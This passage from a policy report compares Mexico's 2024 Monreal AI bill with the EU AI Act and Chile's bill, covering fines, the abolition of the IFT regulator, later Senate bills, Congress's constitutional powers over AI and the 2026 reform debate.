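Companies in the EU get three kinds of help that no published summary of the Monreal bill mentions, one of which is technical standards. The Act's requirements are broad (a high-risk system must be suitably accurate, for instance), and European standards bodies are turning them into detailed specifications. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the matching requirements. Without similar standards, applicants in Mexico would have had to guess what the IFT considered safe enough. But standards take a long time to write, and the European bodies missed their first deadline in 2025.

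The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which companies develop and test new systems with an authority's guidance. In May 2024, within months of Monreal's bill, Senator Lagunes's National Agenda strongly recommended sandboxes for Mexico, according to García Giorgana and colleagues. The same month, Chile's government introduced its own AI bill, with four risk levels on the European model. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), it promoted controlled testing spaces and included measures for smaller companies. Chile's 2023 bill did not include testing spaces or measures for smaller companies.

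Finally, the EU gave companies time to comply. Under the Act as published in 2024, the bans were to apply from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025 and most other rules from August 2026, with another year for AI in regulated products. A Mexican law usually puts such dates in transitional articles at the end, which a law firm's short note may well skip, so their absence from the summaries is weak evidence that the bill had none. If the bill had no transition period, every AI system already on offer in Mexico would have needed authorisation at the same time.

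### Fines

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three main ceilings on fines. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for most other violations, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies.

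Monreal's bill capped fines at 10% of annual income. FairNow expected fines to vary with the severity of the violation, and it lists warnings for minor violations and suspension of the system for severe ones. No source reports separate caps for different levels of severity.

The comparison below shows the maximum penalties for a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion. The Mexican figures rest on the assumption that "income" meant worldwide revenue, and the Chilean figures are converted from the tax units in Chile's bill at approximate 2023 rates.

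| Violation | EU AI Act | Monreal bill | Chilean bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned use of AI | €70 million | €100 million | Prison, from just over 5 to 10 years |
| Most other violations | €30 million | €100 million | About €14,000 |
| Misleading the authorities | €10 million | €100 million | About €28,000 and loss of the authorisation |

The maximum Mexican fine would be much lower if only income earned in Mexico counted. A company with €1 billion in total sales that made 5% of them in Mexico would have had €50 million in Mexican income and faced a maximum fine of €5 million. It is unclear from the short accounts of the bill which income its drafters meant.

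A fine set as a percentage of income is also useless against someone with no income. If the Canadian company behind the free CV tool earned nothing, a 10% fine would be zero. The EU has the same problem with start-ups, because the lower of its two maximum fines applies to them, and 3% of zero is zero. In such cases the authorities' real power is to take the tool off the market.

Mexico's 2014 telecommunications law, which the IFT enforced, already allowed fines of up to 10% of income for providing telecommunications services without permission. Monreal's staff could have taken both the regulator and the percentage fine from that law, so the fine is weaker evidence of European influence than a comparison with Chile alone suggests.

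### The end of the IFT

Within a year of the bill's introduction, Mexico had decided to abolish the IFT, the regulator at the bill's centre. On 28 November 2024 the Senate approved a constitutional reform called "organic simplification", which dissolved seven autonomous bodies, as IAPP's *New authority established for personal data protection in Mexico* reports. The government published the reform on 20 December. The seven bodies included the IFT and the data protection authority, which would also have had an interest in AI.

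The IFT, on which Monreal's AI bill depended, kept working while Congress prepared a new telecommunications law. President Claudia Sheinbaum sent a proposal to the Senate on 23 April 2025. Monreal, by then in the lower house, argued that Congress had to act because the IFT was about to disappear and the future of its powers had to be settled, according to *Tenemos que regular temas como la radiodifusión y las telecomunicaciones* (Curzio, 2025).

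Sheinbaum's proposal gave most of the IFT's powers to the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT), a new part of the federal government. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned that the proposal would hand the regulator a "master key" for blocking digital platforms. In *Principios de libertad de expresión y derechos humanos* (2025), a paper for the rights groups Access Now and Article 19, Sampieri Ortega and Ruiz Guillen objected to putting rule-making, operations and punishment in a single body under the president. They welcomed two changes the government announced on 14 May: it would drop the article on blocking platforms, and a five-member body with technical independence would make decisions.

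The Senate then approved a revised law that replaced the IFT with new regulators, as El Cronista's *Nueva ley en México* reported. The ATDT has been responsible for telecommunications policy since the law took effect in July 2025. The five-member Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, which is part of the ATDT, took over licensing and supervision later that year. A separate antitrust commission handles competition.

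None of these bodies inherited a power to authorise AI systems, because the IFT never had one. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) describes the ATDT as part of a general framework through which Mexico could regulate AI, but notes that the country has no specific AI law. A revived Monreal bill would need to name a new regulator, and choosing the ATDT or its commission would put the approval of AI systems inside the executive. That would be more than a change of name, because a government that can refuse or suspend a chatbot has some control over what people can read.

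Later proposals take different approaches. A bill of February 2026, which Morrison Foerster lists as pending, would regulate AI under the new telecommunications law. According to El Cronista's *Adiós inteligencia artificial*, another proposal in the Senate would create a National AI Authority to issue certifications and impose penalties, with the ATDT as the government's technical arm.

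## The debate over bringing EU-style rules to Mexico

Congress never debated Monreal's bill, so comments on it are few and come mostly from law firms. The wider debate about AI rules for Mexico intensified in 2026, when Morena made the subject a legislative priority. Most people in that debate were discussing later bills, so their points apply to Monreal's only where it had the same features.

### The Monreal bill and the cost of permission

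Basham's lawyers warned in a March 2024 note that the bill's authorisations and fines could affect the development and sale of AI in Mexico. A company that needs permission in Mexico but not in Spain will probably launch in Spain first, and if its product is free or cheap, it may decide that it isn't worth applying for permission in Mexico.

Monreal has since answered the general form of this objection. In *Regulación*, a newspaper column of 13 July, Monreal Ávila (2026) called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. He wrote that regulation is more a compass than a brake, and that innovation does best where the law is clear. He had argued the same in his book *Hacia una ley de inteligencia artificial en México*.

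This is a fair reply to people who want no law at all, but it does little to defend the 2024 bill. Rules give businesses certainty when they can apply them to their own products. The Monreal bill offered little certainty because it defined AI loosely, and even professional readers disagree about which systems needed a licence. A clearer bill could have kept the tiers and avoided most of this uncertainty, so Basham's warning is mainly an argument against the licence.

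### How well tested is the European model?

One argument for EU-style rules is that Mexicans already encounter AI. In El Financiero's *Regulación de la IA en México* (2026), Jaume Sués writes that it is used intensively in banking, insurance, recruitment and the public sector, under laws written for an earlier era. Monreal Ávila argues in his column that without transparency nobody can find out whether an automated decision reproduces prejudice. A rejected job applicant, for instance, cannot know why the software marked her down.

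Sociedad Noticias' *Parlamentos deben regular la IA con supervisión humana* (2026) reports that jurists from Mexico and Spain proposed rules to guarantee human oversight, safety, environmental responsibility and respect for intellectual property. The EU AI Act already has detailed provisions on human oversight and safety, which a Mexican legislature could adapt instead of drafting its own.

Adopting EU-style rules would also help some exporters. Mexican companies that offer AI services in Europe already have to follow European rules, according to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026). If Mexico used the same categories, these companies could reuse much of their documentation at home. They would have saved less work under the Monreal bill, because a European declaration of conformity would not have replaced the IFT's approval.

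In *Legislar sobre inteligencia artificial*, the jurist Pedro Salazar (2026) argues that AI is an instrument and that the law should govern what people do with it. Regulating a language model is a different task from regulating face recognition, a credit algorithm or a diagnostic tool. Salazar also doubts that criminal law, which several Mexican states have used against abuses of generative AI, is the right means. His argument supports risk tiers, such as the EU's list of high-risk uses, without depending on Europe. It is hard to reconcile with a universal licence, which would apply to AI whatever its use.

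The EU has not yet tested the main part of its law, the high-risk rules, which weakens the case for it as a tested model. These rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the date to December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

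Opponents of copying the EU rules can point out that the EU needed more time even though it has standards bodies, a central AI Office and decades of experience with product safety law. Mexico would have had less of all three. Supporters can answer that the EU postponed the dates but kept the risk tiers, so the delay is an argument for a long transition period rather than a different kind of law. Both points are sound. Together they suggest that Mexico could safely copy the structure of the high-risk rules now, but that nobody can yet say what compliance costs or how much harm it prevents.

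### Who would run the system?

A risk-based law needs officials who can judge risk assessments. In *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, López-Portillo (2026) calls for an independent body to coordinate, supervise and regulate AI, with funding, clear powers and academic support. He warns that a rushed law can do as much damage as having no rules. Mexico has moved away from independent regulators since 2024, when it decided to abolish the IFT, its telecoms regulator.

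Sués discusses a bill that is more recent than Monreal's and includes rights over data from the brain. He considers it ambitious and well aligned with international standards. But he thinks the most effective regulation will get companies to build good design and supervision of AI into their ordinary work, which a law cannot achieve by adding articles.

The shortage of expertise is a much stronger objection to the Monreal bill than to the EU AI Act. Most European providers check their own systems, so the authorities can concentrate on complaints, incidents and suspicious products, while the IFT would have had to examine every application. Ten officials each examining one system a week would get through about 500 a year, and a single app store may add that many AI products in far less time. A country with few specialists therefore has good reason to prefer the European procedure.

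Waiting until the specialists exist also has drawbacks. El Imparcial's *México enfrenta el reto de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that experts, officials and business people at a meeting called México IA+ said AI was advancing faster than the law's capacity to regulate it. Regulators also learn by regulating. One compromise would be to start with a few bans and a short list of high-risk uses, then lengthen the list as the staff gain experience.

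López Martínez (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, a column of 7 December, proposes a national law with common guarantees, specialised supervision and a clear way to show that an application can operate safely. The last item could mean either a European conformity assessment or a Mexican licence, and the choice would determine how many officials the law needed.

### Mexican needs and sovereignty

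Some critics object less to the content of European rules than to using them as a starting point. In August 2024, the researcher Paola Ricaurte and others argued for an AI policy built on Mexican needs and sovereignty. *México avanza hacia una ley de IA* (2026), an EFE news agency report published by ABC Color, reports a similar complaint two years later. As Congress worked towards a general law, specialists warned that Mexico lacked a national vision of the role it wanted to play in AI and needed to develop its own capabilities and applications.

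The EU AI Act can't supply that vision because it is mostly a product safety law, which sets out what sellers must do before and after a sale. A Mexican public hospital might need a diagnostic tool trained on Mexican patients, or a chatbot that understands Nahuatl. The Act would make such tools safer, but it wouldn't lead anyone to build them.

The usual reply is that a country can have both a safety law and a plan for developing AI. The Mexican Senate's special commission on AI took this approach when it announced on 30 April 2026 that it was preparing a legal framework together with a national plan, El Economista reports. The law in the commission's working document would "regulate and promote" AI. López-Portillo likewise wants rules that encourage innovation without making the country dependent on foreign technology.

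Sovereignty can also be an argument for stricter rules than Europe's. Monreal Ávila writes in his column that whoever controls data, algorithms and digital infrastructure has an influence that seemed unthinkable a few decades ago. Most of the companies with that influence are foreign, and the licence in his 2024 bill would have given Mexico more control over them than the EU has. The licence was the least European part of the bill, and it might have appealed most to the people who most dislike copying European law.

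### Trade with the United States

Mexico's closest economic partner in AI is the United States, not the EU. López Martínez reports that Mexico exported computer servers worth $82.9 billion in the first half of 2026. These exports grew by 172.1% in the year to June, and 93.9% of them went to the United States. He argues that a country so important to the world's AI infrastructure should have institutions of matching quality, but he does not use these figures to warn against European rules.

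An EU-style AI law would not restrict these exports, because it regulates systems offered or used in the country, not servers shipped abroad. Friction is more likely over software, because American companies make many of the leading AI systems and a Mexican licence requirement would have affected them heavily.

The trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada also limits what Mexico could require for a licence. Article 19.16 bars each country from requiring access to the source code of another member's software as a condition of selling or using it there, although a regulator may request code for a specific investigation or examination. Licensing under the Monreal bill could have complied with this if applicants had to submit only test results and documentation. If the IFT had demanded source code from every applicant, the United States would have had strong grounds for complaint.

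### Later bills and the risk tiers

The Senate commission's working document, published in July 2025, is closer to the EU AI Act than the Monreal bill was. According to El Economista, it has four risk levels. It would ban cognitive manipulation and social scoring, put stronger controls on high-risk systems and require transparency for limited-risk ones. Minimal-impact systems would remain under the general rules for the activity they serve. The document thus avoids two faults of the Monreal bill, which, as summarized, leaves the status of social scoring unclear and imposes extra duties on software as harmless as a spam filter.

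The commission said on 21 April 2026 that it was ready to present a bill, but the session ended that month without a bill reaching the full Senate. Sofía Pérez Gasqué, who heads the software industry association AMITI, nevertheless told El Economista that Mexico would have an AI law.

Senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz of Morena introduced her own bill on 11 February 2026, without waiting for the commission. It covers the public and private sectors and keeps the idea of sorting AI systems into classes, but leaves much of the sorting to a new National AI Agency. The agency would also set criteria for assessing the systems' impact. An agency can respond to new technology faster than Congress can, but a company may not be able to tell from the law which class its product belongs to. Fines would depend on the effects of the violation and the benefit the offender gained, rather than on a simple percentage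 of income like those in Monreal's bill. Congress has sent Ruiz's bill to committees but has not approved it.

### Does Congress have the power?

Before passing the general law in the commission's document, Congress would have to amend Article 3 of the Constitution, which deals with education and science, and Article 73, which lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate. The main legal objection to a general AI law is now that Article 73 doesn't mention AI.

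Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, sets out the objection that the states can argue they have room to regulate AI within their own areas of authority. Article 124 of the Constitution reserves to the states and Mexico City every power not expressly given to the federation, and Article 73 still did not mention AI after the amendments published up to 2 June 2026. If all the states regulated AI, Mexico could end up with 31 definitions of it and as many sets of penalties, although a system made in one state can easily affect people in all the others.

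Riviera Maya News lists seven Mexican states that have passed their own AI legislation since 2024: the State of Mexico, Sinaloa, Querétaro, Michoacán, Oaxaca, Jalisco and San Luis Potosí.

The objection still leaves Congress some power over AI. Section XVII of Article 73 covers telecommunications and information technologies, and section X covers commerce, financial services and labour. Congress could probably use these powers to regulate a bank's credit-scoring program or a company's hiring tool. It would have more difficulty regulating face recognition by state police, because much of policing belongs to the states.

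The constitutional basis Congress needs also depends on the kind of law it wants to pass. In Mexico, a federal law governs matters that belong to the federation, while a general law divides a subject between the federation and the states and binds both. Monreal proposed a federal law in 2024 that would have put a telecommunications regulator in charge, so he could have defended much of it under section XVII. The Senate commission wants a general law, which needs a firmer constitutional basis.

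On 19 February 2025, Monreal, by then a deputy, proposed adding artificial intelligence to section XVII of Article 73, which lists Congress's powers. He may have come to doubt that Congress could already legislate on AI, or he may only have wanted to prevent lawsuits. The amendment failed to advance, and the text of Article 73 remained unchanged in June 2026.

### Monreal and the reform of August 2026

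On 21 July 2026, Monreal announced that AI would be a priority in the session beginning in September, and said that a law should both protect rights and promote innovation (Vázquez, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*). AI regulation was one of five priority projects for Morena's deputies (El Imparcial, 2026, *Diputados alistan cinco reformas prioritarias para septiembre*). A week later, Monreal told journalists that Mexico was late and should already be legislating. He admitted that no AI bill, including one of his own, had made progress (Díaz, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal llama a acelerar la regulación de la inteligencia artificial*).

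Monreal now makes his case with little reference to Europe. His July column opens with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, then discusses faked videos, digital fraud and the manipulation of political content. He mentions other countries mainly to argue for urgency, writing that Mexico cannot just watch while they set the rules. His main argument does not appeal to the EU AI Act or to risk tiers. If Monreal did write the 2024 column in Plaza de Armas, which urged countries like Mexico to study each step of the European process, his emphasis has changed a good deal.

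Two weeks after Monreal's announcement, Gabriela Jiménez Godoy, his deputy in the parliamentary group, filed the constitutional reform with the Permanent Commission, which sits while Congress is in recess. Like Monreal's 2025 amendment, it would change section XVII of Article 73, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026). Monreal's role seems to have been to put AI on the party's agenda, though the proposal closely resembles his earlier one.

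Jiménez's text would let Congress pass laws on the "use and implementation" of AI systems, according to Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). That wording clearly covers an employer's hiring tool, but it less clearly covers training a model, which happens before anyone uses or implements it. A rule like the Monreal bill's on consent for training data might therefore still face a challenge.

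Her main argument in the proposal is that without federal authority, Mexico is heading towards fragmented regulation, with 32 parallel regimes, including Mexico City's. Riviera Maya News reports that after the reform, Congress should consult the state legislatures before it writes the AI law itself. The reform would therefore give Congress the power to regulate AI without specifying how, and Congress could pass a European-style law or something quite different.

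A constitutional amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the members present in each chamber and the approval of a majority of the state legislatures. In mid-November, López-Portillo wrote that Congress wanted to regulate AI before the end of the year, but by early December there was no sign that either chamber had voted on the proposed amendment.

President Sheinbaum has set a slower pace. In September she opposed banning AI and called for a debate among experts and citizens (Uribe, 2026, *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*). On 3 December she called regulation indispensable (Gutierrez, 2026, *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*), but announced that forums with specialists and legislators would begin only in 2027. Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) presented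 this as a postponement. López Martínez saw an opportunity to build a proper legal response.

Monreal praised Sheinbaum's plan for a broad discussion in his July column, but two weeks later he complained that Mexico was already late. If Congress waits for the forums, Mexico won't have a general AI law until at least three years after his first bill.
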